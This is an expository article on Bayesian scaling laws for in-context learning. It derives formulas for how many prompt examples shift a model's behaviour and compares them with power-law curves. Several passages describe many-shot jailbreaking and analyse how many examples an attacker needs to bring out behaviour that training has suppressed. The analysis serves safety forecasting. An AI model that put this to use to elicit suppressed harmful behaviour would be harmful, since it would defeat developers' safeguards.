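# Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning and forecasts of behaviour change

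## In-context learning curves and Bayesian updating

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour in response to examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text (a token), and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. For example, someone who wants film reviews sorted into positive and negative can paste a few sorted reviews into the prompt and add a new one, and the model will usually continue the pattern. A Bayesian scaling law for in-context learning is a formula that predicts how closely the model follows the pattern as the number of examples grows. It treats each example as evidence about which task the prompt contains.

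*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, classified prompts by the number of examples they contain: none (zero-shot), one (one-shot), or as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 at the time (few-shot). Each example is a "shot", and n is the number of shots. As models came to accept longer prompts, researchers began to use dozens or hundreds of examples, a practice called many-shot in-context learning.

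### A task with swapped labels

In-context learning is hard to see when the examples demonstrate what the model would have done anyway. Swapping the labels makes it visible. Suppose a prompt lists film reviews, with every enthusiastic review labelled NEG and every hostile one labelled POS, and ends with an enthusiastic review that has no label. A model that follows the examples will answer NEG, while one that relies on the labels' ordinary meanings will answer POS.

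Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran this test on eight small open models. With no examples in the prompt, one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, correctly labelled over 90% of the reviews in two collections. One swapped example lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Eight lowered it by more than 40 points, and slightly more than half of its answers then followed the swapped labels. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples in a prompt cannot override the meaning of a label in models of this size.

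That seems too strong for a test that stops at eight examples, because a model halfway through a change would produce the same numbers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tried swapped labels on sentences from financial news, with three labels instead of two, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, whose main experiments use the same Llama model. The model adopted the swapped labels, but it needed many more examples than in their other tasks.

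Model size also matters. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, put 16 examples of each label in the prompt and averaged accuracy over a set of two-label tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% when every label was swapped, so it was largely following the swapped labels. Small models' scores barely changed. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that only large models can override a label's meaning. That may be right, but testing with one number of examples cannot show whether a small model would never switch or would switch with more examples.

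An in-context learning curve shows the probability that a model gives to the demonstrated answer (here, the swapped label) as a function of n. Bigelow and colleagues describe a typical curve in which the probability changes slowly at first, then rapidly around a transition point, usually near 0.5, and finally levels off.

Bigelow and colleagues based most of their curves on personality questions, where the model says whether it would make a given statement. They measured the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No", which carry more information than counts of right and wrong answers. For each value of n, they averaged the results from 100 random sequences of examples, so the result for a single prompt can differ from the smooth curve.

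Many researchers plot the negative log-likelihood instead of the probability. This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated answer. A probability of 1 becomes 0, 0.5 becomes 0.69, and 0.1 becomes 2.30, so lower values mean more likely answers. On this scale, the same curve slopes downward.

### Updating on one example at a time

Bayes' theorem gives a simple reason for the slow start, the steep middle and the plateau. The review prompt has two candidate tasks, ordinary labelling and swapped labelling. Each task has a prior, which is its weight before any examples. Suppose the prior is 1% for swapped labelling, since such prompts are rare, and 99% for ordinary labelling.

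Now a rave review appears with the label NEG. The likelihood is the probability of that label under a given task. Say it is 0.8 if the task is swapped labelling (people and models make mistakes, so it is less than 1) and 0.2 if the task is ordinary labelling. The example is then four times as probable under the swapped task. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

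0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.039

This new weight is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next example. One example has raised the swapped task's weight from 1% to 3.9%.

The arithmetic becomes simpler with odds. The prior odds of the swapped task are 1 to 99, and each example multiplies them by 4, provided the examples are independent of each other once the task is fixed. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

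log posterior odds = log prior odds + n × log likelihood ratio

In the example, the log odds start at −4.60 and rise by 1.39 with every shot. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts log odds x back to a probability. It is close to 0 for large negative x, equals 0.5 at x = 0, and is close to 1 for large positive x. A straight line in log odds therefore becomes an S-shaped curve in probability.

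| n | Log odds of swapped task | Posterior of swapped task | Probability of swapped label | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 0.010 | 0.21 | 1.58 |
| 1 | −3.21 | 0.039 | 0.22 | 1.50 |
| 2 | −1.82 | 0.139 | 0.28 | 1.26 |
| 3 | −0.44 | 0.393 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.721 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 0.912 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 3.72 | 0.976 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 6.50 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

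Every shot in the table provides equally strong evidence, but the first moves the posterior by 3 percentage points, the fourth by 33, and the seventh and eighth together by about 2. So a sudden change in behaviour need not mean that the evidence suddenly got stronger, or that the fourth example was more informative than the others.

An experimenter can observe only the fourth column, the probability of the swapped label. This is an average over the two tasks, 0.8 times the posterior of the swapped task plus 0.2 times the posterior of the ordinary one. It levels off at 0.8 rather than 1 because even a model certain of the swapped task would give that label a probability of only 0.8.

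If the prior were ten times smaller, at 0.1%, the posterior curve would keep its shape and move right by about 1.7 shots. If instead each shot carried half as much evidence on the log scale, the curve would flatten, and the number of shots needed to make the two tasks equally likely would double from 3.3 to 6.6.

Real models usually need more examples than this toy calculation suggests, and in many of them each additional example seems to have less effect than the one before. "Belief" is shorthand here for a weight in a formula fitted to a model's outputs, and a good fit does not show that the model stores or computes such a weight.

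### Where the Bayesian reading came from

The GPT-3 paper left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern it met in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that the paper's terms were meant to be neutral on this question. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), proposed the second answer. Their example is a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Xie and colleagues trace this to the coherence of ordinary documents. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it infers what kind of document it is in. They call this hidden property a concept. When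 a prompt lists examples that share a concept, the model infers that concept in the same way. In their formula, the model's prediction is an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by the probability of that concept given the prompt. More examples concentrate the weight on the shared concept.

A list of examples doesn't read like ordinary text, though, since no biography jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still works in the limit of many examples, as long as each example provides more information about the concept than is lost at the unnatural joins between examples. The proof assumes a simplified kind of pretraining text, a model that has learned the distribution of that text perfectly, and a concept that occurs in it. The last assumption mattered in their small synthetic experiments, where in-context learning failed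 on concepts absent from the training data. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) credits them with the first Bayesian account, and later papers still use the idea. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) derives the same posterior odds over tasks. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) also uses a model that adds accumulating evidence to prior log odds, to test whether language models infer hidden structure or copy recent tokens. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues turned the proposal into a formula for the learning curve. They say their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not claim to have proved it.

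### Behaviour that training has made unlikely

Swapped sentiment labels are harmless, but the same curves matter for safety when the examples demonstrate something developers have trained a model not to do.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large collection. They then use post-training to shape its behaviour, for instance towards following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest kind of post-training: the model goes on predicting the next token, but only on texts that show the wanted behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of outputs. It trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred output in each pair relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. A suppressed behaviour is one that the pretrained model would show but that post-training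 has made unlikely.

The sentiment experiments already contain a mild case. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, the same models after fine-tuning on instructions. With all labels swapped, the original models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, well below chance, so they were following the swap. The Flan-PaLM models never fell below chance, which means instruction tuning had made it harder to get the models to follow the swap.

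In Bayesian terms, this could have happened in two ways, and Wei and colleagues tested only one prompt length, so their results can't show which occurred. The tuning may have lowered the prior of the swapped task, in which case a somewhat longer prompt would make up for it. Or it may have made the model worse at the swapped task even once it has identified that task, in which case the curve would level off lower, however many examples the prompt contained. The difference matters a lot for a harmful behaviour, because if a developer has only lowered the prior, the behaviour will be rare in short conversations but anyone willing to write a long enough prompt can still elicit it.

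### Forecasting from the first few points

Measurements with only a few examples can be a poor guide to how many more will change a model's behaviour. In the table above, the probability of the swapped label is 0.21, 0.22 and 0.28 with zero, one and two examples. A straight line through the first and last of these values reaches 0.5 after about eight examples, but the actual curve reaches it between the third and the fourth. The accuracy of a forecast from short prompts therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which is the practical reason to derive that shape from a theory of what the examples do.

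Arora and colleagues name several uses for a good forecast. One is deciding how many examples to put in a prompt. Examples take up space and computation, so a team that has tried a handful would like to know whether several hundred would help enough to justify including them. Another is anticipating failures in long contexts, above all many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests until the target model also complies. A developer could test short prompts and estimate how long an attack would have to be to succeed.

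Developers also want to know how much fine-tuning is needed to keep a behaviour suppressed. They work backwards from the longest prompt a user can send to find the amount of training that keeps the in-context learning curve low up to that length.

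## How the Bayesian scaling law is derived

The swapped-label calculation used two tasks and made-up likelihoods. Arora and colleagues extend it to any number of tasks and derive a formula whose parameters researchers can estimate from a measured in-context learning curve. One step in the derivation holds only under a condition that real prompts rarely meet, which limits how literally the fitted values can be interpreted.

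### An idealised learner

The learner in their model reads a document D, a sequence of n symbols from a finite alphabet. Each symbol stands for one whole example, such as a review with its label. The learner has a finite list of tasks, T₁ to T_M, and a prior weight ρₘ for each task Tₘ, with the weights adding up to 1. Each task also has a fixed probability p(σ | Tₘ) for every symbol σ. The swapped-label prompt was the case with M = 2.

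Arora and colleagues add the strong condition that the examples may affect the next prediction only through the posterior over tasks. Shuffling the examples then can't change the prediction, because the posterior depends on a product of probabilities, which is the same in any order. The learner also can't simply copy the most recent answer. A real model may well be sensitive to order and copy recent answers. Averaging over many random sequences, as Bigelow and colleagues did, removes the effects of order from the curve but doesn't make the model itself any less sensitive to order.

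A task outside the finite list has a prior of zero, so its posterior stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains. In this model, then, examples shift weight among behaviours the learner already has but never teach it a new one.

### The law for any number of tasks

Bayes' theorem gives the posterior of task Tₘ after the document D:

p(Tₘ | D) = ρₘ p(D | Tₘ) / Σⱼ ρⱼ p(D | Tⱼ)

The sum runs over all M tasks. Given the task, the examples are independent, so the probability of the whole document is the product of the probabilities of its n examples:

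p(D | Tₘ) = p(D₁ | Tₘ) × p(D₂ | Tₘ) × … × p(Dₙ | Tₘ)

As before, the prediction averages over the tasks, weighted by their posteriors:

p(σ | D) = Σₘ p(σ | Tₘ) p(Tₘ | D)

Substituting the posterior and the product into this average gives:

p(σ | D) = [Σₘ ρₘ p(σ | Tₘ) p(D₁ | Tₘ) … p(Dₙ | Tₘ)] / [Σₘ ρₘ p(D₁ | Tₘ) … p(Dₙ | Tₘ)]

This is exact for any document, but nobody could plot it against n, because it depends on which examples the prompt contains and not just on how many. Now suppose that every example is the same symbol and that the answer to be predicted is that symbol too. Write Pₘ for its probability under task Tₘ. Each product of n equal factors becomes a power:

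p(n) = Σₘ ρₘ Pₘ^(n+1) / Σₘ ρₘ Pₘ^n

This is the basic form of the Bayesian scaling law. The numerator has one more factor of Pₘ than the denominator because it includes the next answer. With no examples, the formula reduces to Σₘ ρₘ Pₘ, the average of Pₘ weighted by the priors. As n grows, the task with the largest Pₘ dominates both sums, and the curve levels off at that task's Pₘ.

The curve is a single S with two tasks, but it can climb in steps with three or more. Suppose a model has an ordinary, a brusque and an abusive persona, which give rude answers with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. The brusque persona has a prior of 1%, the abusive one has a prior of one in a million, and the ordinary one has the rest. As rude examples accumulate, the brusque persona overtakes the ordinary one after about 3, but the abusive persona overtakes the brusque one only after about 16. The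 probability of a rude answer is 0.49 after five examples and 0.51 after ten. Someone who stopped testing at ten would conclude that the curve had levelled off at one half, although it reaches 0.90 by the twenty-fifth example.

### Why the examples have to be identical

In the main text of their paper, Arora and colleagues state the theorem for examples sampled from any distribution over the alphabet, but in the appendix they prove it only for "one-hot" distributions, which put all their probability on a single symbol. They thank Rylan Schaeffer in the acknowledgements for finding a mistake in the proof and helping to correct it. They don't describe the mistake, but the last step of the proof needs exactly this one-hot condition, so they probably added it as the correction and didn't update the main text.

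For examples that vary, the more general statement replaces Pₘ with the expected probability under Tₘ of a randomly sampled example. Since the examples are independent, this amounts to averaging the numerator and denominator separately over all possible prompts, then dividing the first average by the second. An experimenter who averages over many prompts instead measures the average of the ratio, which need not equal the ratio of the averages.

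A case with only two symbols, A and B, shows the difference. Task 1 produces A 60% of the time, Task 2 produces A 90% of the time, and each produces B otherwise. Each task has a prior of 0.5, and the examples in the prompt come from Task 1. The average probability of such an example is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 under Task 1 and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 under Task 2.

With no examples, the expected probability of the next symbol is 0.55. With one example, the formula gives:

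(0.52² + 0.58²) / (0.52 + 0.58) = 0.552

Now take the two possible prompts separately. If the example is A, Task 1's posterior falls to 0.4, and the expected probability of the next symbol is 0.4 × 0.52 + 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.556. If it is B, Task 1's posterior rises to 0.8, and the expected probability is 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.532. The example is A 60% of the time, so the true mean is:

0.6 × 0.556 + 0.4 × 0.532 = 0.546

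The gap is tiny, but the formula has risen from 0.55 while the true mean has fallen. The gap widens with more examples. The formula approaches 0.58, as if the learner were becoming certain of Task 2, even though every example came from Task 1. An actual Bayesian learner becomes certain of Task 1, so its curve falls to 0.52.

This happens because B is rarer than A but much stronger evidence. B is four times as likely under Task 1 as under Task 2, whereas A is only 1.5 times as likely under Task 2 as under Task 1. Log probabilities add across examples, so the posterior ends up on the task with the highest average log probability per example, not the highest average probability. Arora and colleagues write that it ends up on the task under which the examples have the highest expected probability, which is right for identical examples but gives the wrong task here.

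How much this matters depends on the prompt. The examples don't have to be identical, because the derivation still holds if each task gives every example the same probability. A prompt with forty different reviews would meet this condition if the swapped label were equally likely for every review under swapped labelling, and equally likely for every review under ordinary labelling. Personality questions come fairly close to meeting it when every answer demonstrates the same trait.

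Text sampled from a random process is further from the one-hot case that the proof requires, and the paper itself models a task by sampling examples from it. If the task were one-hot, its examples would have a probability of exactly 1 under it, and there would be no need to fit that probability. In two of their three fitted versions of the law, Arora and colleagues also force a task's examples to be more probable under that task than under the others. They report that this makes the fit slightly worse and the parameters easier to interpret. This constraint would prevent the error in the two-symbol example, but only by excluding the correct values of 0.52 and 0.58.

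So the theorem doesn't establish the law for prompts with varied examples. For those prompts, the formula is a plausible guess at the shape of the curve, and its use has to be justified by how well it fits data.

### Two tasks and the learning efficiency

The theorem assumes one Bayesian update per example. A language model reads its prompt token by token, though, and an example may contain many tokens or few, and more information or less. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply n by a fitted number K, the learning efficiency:

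p(n) = Σₘ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn+1) / Σₘ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn)

With K = 0.2, five shots have the effect of one full update, and with K = 3, one shot has the effect of three updates. The extra 1 in the numerator stays outside K because the curve still shows the probability of a single answer. K is a practical addition that does not appear in the theorem, which is equivalent to setting K = 1.

Modelling M tasks together requires M² + M + 1 parameters: the probability of each task's examples under every task (M²), a prior for each task (M), and K. For five tasks, that is 31 parameters. Arora and colleagues reduce the total to 3M + 1, or 16 for five tasks, by setting some of the probabilities equal to each other.

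Most questions about a suppressed behaviour need only two tasks, the demonstrated one and its competitor. Call their priors ρ+ and ρ−, which add up to 1. The in-task probability P+ is the probability of the demonstrated answer if the model were certain of the demonstrated task, and the off-task probability P− is the probability of the same answer under the competitor. The law becomes:

p(n) = [ρ+ (P+)^(Kn+1) + ρ− (P−)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ+ (P+)^(Kn) + ρ− (P−)^(Kn)]

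This is hard to read, but a little rearranging helps. The posterior of the demonstrated task, w(n), is its share of the denominator:

w(n) = ρ+ (P+)^(Kn) / [ρ+ (P+)^(Kn) + ρ− (P−)^(Kn)]

Dividing the top and bottom by ρ+ (P+)^(Kn) gives:

w(n) = 1 / [1 + (ρ−/ρ+) × (P−/P+)^(Kn)]

This is the sigmoid function of the log odds:

w(n) = sigmoid(log(ρ+/ρ−) + K·n·log(P+/P−))

The prediction averages P+ and P− with weights w(n) and 1 − w(n), so:

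p(n) = P− + (P+ − P−) × sigmoid(log(ρ+/ρ−) + K·n·log(P+/P−))

P− is the lower bound of the curve and P+ is its upper bound. The prior sets how far below zero the log odds start, and each shot adds K·log(P+/P−) to them.

### How many examples it takes

The crossing point n* is the number of shots at which the demonstrated task and its competitor have equal weight. The log odds are then zero, so:

log(ρ+/ρ−) + K·n*·log(P+/P−) = 0

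n* = log(ρ−/ρ+) / (K·log(P+/P−))

At this point the probability of the demonstrated answer is halfway between P− and P+, which is 0.5 only if P− and P+ add up to 1. If the demonstrated task has the larger prior, the model gives it more weight even before the first example, and n* is negative. If P+ equals P−, the examples provide no evidence, so the weights never cross.

For a behaviour with ρ+ = 0.01, P+ = 0.9, P− = 0.1 and K = 0.2, the prior odds against it are 99 to 1, and log 99 is 4.60. Each shot lowers the log odds against it by 0.2 × log 9 = 0.439, so n* is about 10.5. If training cuts the prior to 0.001 and changes nothing else, the odds against the behaviour become 999 to 1, log 999 is 6.91, and n* is about 15.7. The tenfold cut in the prior therefore raises n* by about five shots.

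| n | Posterior, prior 1% | Probability of the behaviour, prior 1% | Probability of the behaviour, prior 0.1% | Probability of the behaviour, prior 1%, ceiling 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 0.880 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.985 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

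As in the swapped-label example, a smaller prior only moves the curve to the right. With these values of K, P+ and P−, the posterior takes ten examples to go from 10% to 90%, whatever the prior. In the column for the smaller prior, the first five examples raise the probability by less than one percentage point, and the next ten raise it by 33.

The value of n* is inversely proportional to K but depends only logarithmically on the prior. Halving K in the example doubles n* from 10.5 to 20.9, and getting the same delay from the prior alone would require a prior about a hundred times smaller. With these numbers, keeping n* above 100 shots would require an unrealistically small prior, below about 1 in 10^19. This assumes that evidence keeps growing in proportion to n. If later examples add less than earlier ones, the prior would not need to be as small.

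Making the well-behaved persona stricter can also make a model easier to shift. Suppose that training leaves the prior at 1% but lowers P−, the well-behaved persona's probability of showing the behaviour, from 0.1 to 0.01. With no examples, the behaviour's overall probability falls from 10.8% to 1.9%. But each example of the behaviour is now stronger evidence against the well-behaved persona, so n* falls from 10.5 to 5.1. A developer who tested only with empty prompts would see the improvement but miss that an attacker now needs about half as many examples. This calculation holds ρ+ and K fixed, and real training may change them too.

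### A high posterior with a low ceiling

As the posterior approaches 1, the probability of the behaviour rises only to P+. The last column of the table has the same prior and K as the main example, but P+ is 0.3 and P− is 0.033. Their ratio is still 9, so the posterior and n* are unchanged. After 25 shots, the demonstrated task has 99.8% of the weight, but the model shows the behaviour only 30% of the time.

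A ceiling may be low because training has damaged the model's ability to do the task, or because the task allows many answers and no single one is very likely. In either case, someone who wants the behaviour may do better with more attempts than with more examples. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.3 probability of success, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten succeeds.

### An earlier theorem about long prompts

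The idea that a long enough prompt can overcome a small prior is older than the scaling law. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. α corresponds to ρ+, because the ill-behaved component is the one an attacker wants to bring out. They score every sentence from −1 to +1 on a behaviour, such as politeness, and judge a model by the average score of the sentences it produces.

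Their theorem assumes that α is greater than zero, however small, and that the ill-behaved component's average score is at most γ, a negative number. The two components must also remain distinguishable. However much of the ill-behaved component's text has come before, the log likelihood ratio of its next sentence, taken in favour of that component over the other, must average more than β (this average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the model's average score as close to γ as the attacker wants. Training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it therefore doesn't protect the model against every prompt.

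A rough calculation from these definitions shows how the length of the prompt depends on the prior. Take n sentences written by the ill-behaved component. Their combined log likelihood ratio is more than nβ on average, so at least one such sequence must exceed nβ. The log odds of the ill-behaved component start at log(α/(1 − α)). With that sequence as the prompt, they are above zero once n reaches:

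log((1 − α)/α) / β

This is the expression for n* with β in place of K·log(P+/P−). When α is small, cutting it by another factor of ten adds about 2.3/β sentences to n*. If β equals the evidence per shot in the worked example, 0.439, then a weight of 1% again gives an n* of 10.5, and a tenfold cut in the weight again adds about five sentences.

When the two components have equal weight, the average score is still not close to γ, because half of it comes from the well-behaved component. If the ill-behaved component keeps scoring γ or lower after any prompt, the model's score is within ε of γ once the well-behaved component's weight falls below ε/2. This takes roughly log(2/ε)/β further sentences, or about seven for ε = 0.1 in the same example.

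Because β is an average of log ratios, this argument also works for varied sentences, where the scaling law's average probabilities can mislead. In the two-symbol example, the average log ratio is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31 in favour of Task 1, the right task. But the theorem shows only that a prompt exists, and an attacker would still have to find it. It also doesn't give the probability of the behaviour at each n, so a developer couldn't use it to draw an in-context learning curve.

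Wolf and colleagues describe the result as applying, within their framework, to any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing, but the framework excludes some of these behaviours. For example, a model might produce a rude sentence 1% of the time at random, whatever came before. Rudeness then has a finite probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't cover this model because it has no persistently rude component. If it had one with weight α that wrote only rude sentences, the probability of n rude sentences in a row would be at least α for every n. That probability is 0.01^n, which falls towards zero, so α would have to be zero. Real models aren't like this for every behaviour, since their answers do change as examples accumulate. But how often a behaviour appears without a prompt isn't enough to establish whether a lasting component produces it.

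The argument above also doesn't need every new sentence to carry at least β of evidence. In the conference version of *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) note that the evidence per sentence may shrink towards zero as a power of the prompt's length. The argument still holds only if the evidence shrinks slowly enough that its total grows without limit.

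They also report preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that uses people's preferences between outputs, makes undesired behaviours more distinguishable. In the formula, this would raise β, much as a stricter competitor lowered P− in the worked example, while the same training lowered α. Each sentence of the attacker's prompt would then carry more evidence, which would offset part of the protection gained from a smaller prior.

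## The power law and other competing curves

Researchers were describing in-context learning curves with a power law before the Bayesian scaling law was derived. In a power law, each doubling of the number of examples removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the curve's final level. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with the power law and with two other curves that level off at both ends. The four curves can look similar over the measured range and still differ a lot beyond it.

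### The power law

The power law is a formula for the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated answer:

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + c

The floor c is the value that the curve approaches as n grows. It corresponds to a probability of e^(−c), which plays the same role as the ceiling P+ in the Bayesian law. C is the curve's height above the floor at n = 1, and the slope α sets how quickly the height above the floor shrinks as n grows. With α = 1, doubling the number of examples halves the height, while with α = 0.5, halving it takes four times as many examples. If c is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot.

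The formula breaks down at n = 0. As n approaches zero, n^(−α) grows without limit, which would mean that a model gives the demonstrated answer zero probability before it sees an example. In the version that Arora and colleagues fitted, the floor c can also fall below zero, which would give a probability above 1 at large n.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues reported in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) that the negative log-likelihood of demonstrated answers falls as a power law in n. Arora and colleagues describe two justifications for choosing that curve. The first is that power laws already described many other things about language models, particularly how their errors fall during training. The second is a set of toy derivations by Anil and colleagues in which attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier parts of its prompt, produces a power law.

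Earlier that year, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, had found a similar law for sequences of numbers. They gave a LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters a series of about a thousand values from a known process, such as one that jumps at random between four states, with no instructions. They compared the model's prediction for the next value with the true probabilities. For most processes, the error fell as a power of the length of the series. The exceptions were two kinds of Brownian motion, a random walk, for which the error levelled off after about 100 values. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way these walks keep moving into new ranges of values, while the other processes settle into a stable distribution.

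Their curves have the same shape as those of Anil and colleagues, but the slopes aren't comparable. Their study counted values in a series instead of question-and-answer examples, and it measured either the distance between two probability distributions or a squared error instead of the negative log-likelihood.

### Two curves with a plateau at each end

Anil and colleagues also proposed a bounded power law, which stays finite at n = 0:

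NLL(n) = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + c

Here the curve starts at C + c and falls towards c, so C is the total drop. The new parameter n_c is roughly the number of examples at which the curve starts to behave like a power law. The curve has barely dropped when n is well below n_c, but once n is well above it, the 1 in the formula becomes negligible and the curve approximately follows C·(n/n_c)^(−α) + c. The formula is also an ordinary power law in n + n_c, as if the prompt had contained n_c examples before the first one. Arora and colleagues note that Anil and colleagues gave no theoretical reason for this version.

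The bounded law reminded Arora and colleagues of the logistic function, another name for the sigmoid, so they added a third rival:

NLL(n) = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + c

C and c mean the same as before, and n_c is now the point where the curve has fallen exactly halfway. The formula differs from the bounded law only in that the 1 sits outside the power, so the two are identical when α = 1.

The two curves start differently for other values of α. The bounded law always falls fastest at the first example, but the logistic curve does so only if α is 1 or less. If α is greater than 1, the logistic curve starts flat and falls fastest later, as the swapped-label curve did.

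The two-task Bayesian law is a sigmoid in n, whereas the logistic curve is a sigmoid in log n. In the Bayesian law, every shot adds the same amount to the log odds. In the logistic curve, every doubling of n adds the same amount to the corresponding quantity, so the hundredth example counts for far less than the first. A sigmoid approaches its final level exponentially in its variable. The Bayesian law therefore levels off exponentially in n, while the logistic curve levels off as e^(−α·log n) = n^(−α), a power law in n. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) warns that calling a learning curve "exponential" or "power-law" means something only if one also names the variable.

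The table compares the four curves. The Bayesian column uses the main example from the previous section, with a prior of 1%, P+ = 0.9, P− = 0.1 and K = 0.2. The other three curves have the same floor of 0.105, with C = 2.12, α = 2 and, where it applies, n_c = 10.

| n | Bayesian | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic in log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.23 | infinite | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.23 | 1.86 | 2.20 |
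| 4 | 1.94 | 0.24 | 1.19 | 1.93 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 256 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

These curves are not best fits, and fitting would bring them closer together, but some of the differences come from the formulas themselves. The logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian one up to four examples, then falls much more slowly. The power law has to start falling immediately, and it makes most of its drop between the first example and the fourth. A smaller α would slow the fall, but the curve would then take much longer to reach the floor.

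None of the three competing curves has a parameter for the prior. If training changes C or α, the formula alone doesn't show whether the model now assigns a lower prior probability to the demonstrated task or learns less from each example.

### How attention could produce a power law

A simple attention mechanism is enough to produce a power law. The following sketch illustrates how, but it is not Anil and colleagues' derivation.

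An attention head, one of the components that carry out attention in a model, gives each earlier part of the prompt a weight and outputs a weighted average. Suppose each example has raw weight a and everything else in the prompt has a combined raw weight B. The head divides by the total so that the shares add up to 1, and n examples therefore receive this share of the attention:

na / (na + B)

Now suppose that attention to an example always leads to the demonstrated answer, and that attention to anything else leads to it with probability q, the model's default. The probability of the demonstrated answer is then:

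p(n) = (na + qB) / (na + B)

With n_c = B/a, the gap between this probability and 1 is:

1 − p(n) = (1 − q) / (1 + n/n_c)

When p is close to 1, its negative log-likelihood is about 1 − p, so for large n it is about (1 − q)·n_c/n, a power law with slope 1. If q is 0.1 and n_c is 10, the gap 1 − p is 0.9 with no examples, 0.45 with 10, 0.08 with 100 and 0.009 with 1,000. The head produces this curve without Bayesian updating. Each example adds the same raw weight, but the total grows, so each new example changes the shares less.

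*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) derives power laws from a more complete toy model, a solvable version of a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) that infers a linear relationship from examples in its context. The derivation assumes that the data and the task themselves follow power laws, assumptions known as source and capacity conditions.

According to Arora and colleagues, the toy models of Anil and colleagues predict a pure power law, which levels off only at large n, but curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. Arora and colleagues conclude that the toy models must have missed the real mechanism.

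I'd expect the first half of that argument to hold for almost any model.

If a model gives the demonstrated answer some probability before the first example, its negative log-likelihood at n = 0 is finite. A pure power law must fail there because it goes to infinity as n approaches 0. On a logarithmic axis, n = 0 is infinitely far to the left of n = 1, so the model's curve must flatten in that direction.

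The conclusion about the mechanism doesn't follow, though. The attention head above has a plateau at small n because it has a default answer, and its gap follows the bounded power law exactly, with α = 1. Removing the default (q = 0) and looking only at large n gives back the pure power law. The objection therefore rules out the simplest form of the curve and any derivation that ignores what the model does without examples, but it doesn't rule out attention as the cause.

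A slow start on an ordinary axis would be better evidence against this head, because its gap always shrinks fastest at the first example. But a small change to the head could also produce a slow start. If each example's raw weight grew in proportion to n, the total weight would grow as n², and the gap would follow the logistic curve with α = 2. Identifying the mechanism would therefore require looking inside the model, because too many mechanisms could produce the same curve.

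### How quickly the gap closes

Under the Bayesian law with identical examples, the gap to the ceiling eventually shrinks exponentially. Write r for the evidence per shot, K·log(P+/P−). The gap is P+ − P− times the competitor's remaining weight:

P+ − p(n) = (P+ − P−) / (1 + (ρ+/ρ−)·e^(rn))

Once the demonstrated task is much more probable than any alternative, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and each further shot multiplies the gap by e^(−r). In the worked example, this factor is 0.64, so each shot removes about 36% of the remaining gap. Under a power law with α = 2, the sixty-fifth shot removes only 3% of the remaining gap, and later shots remove less.

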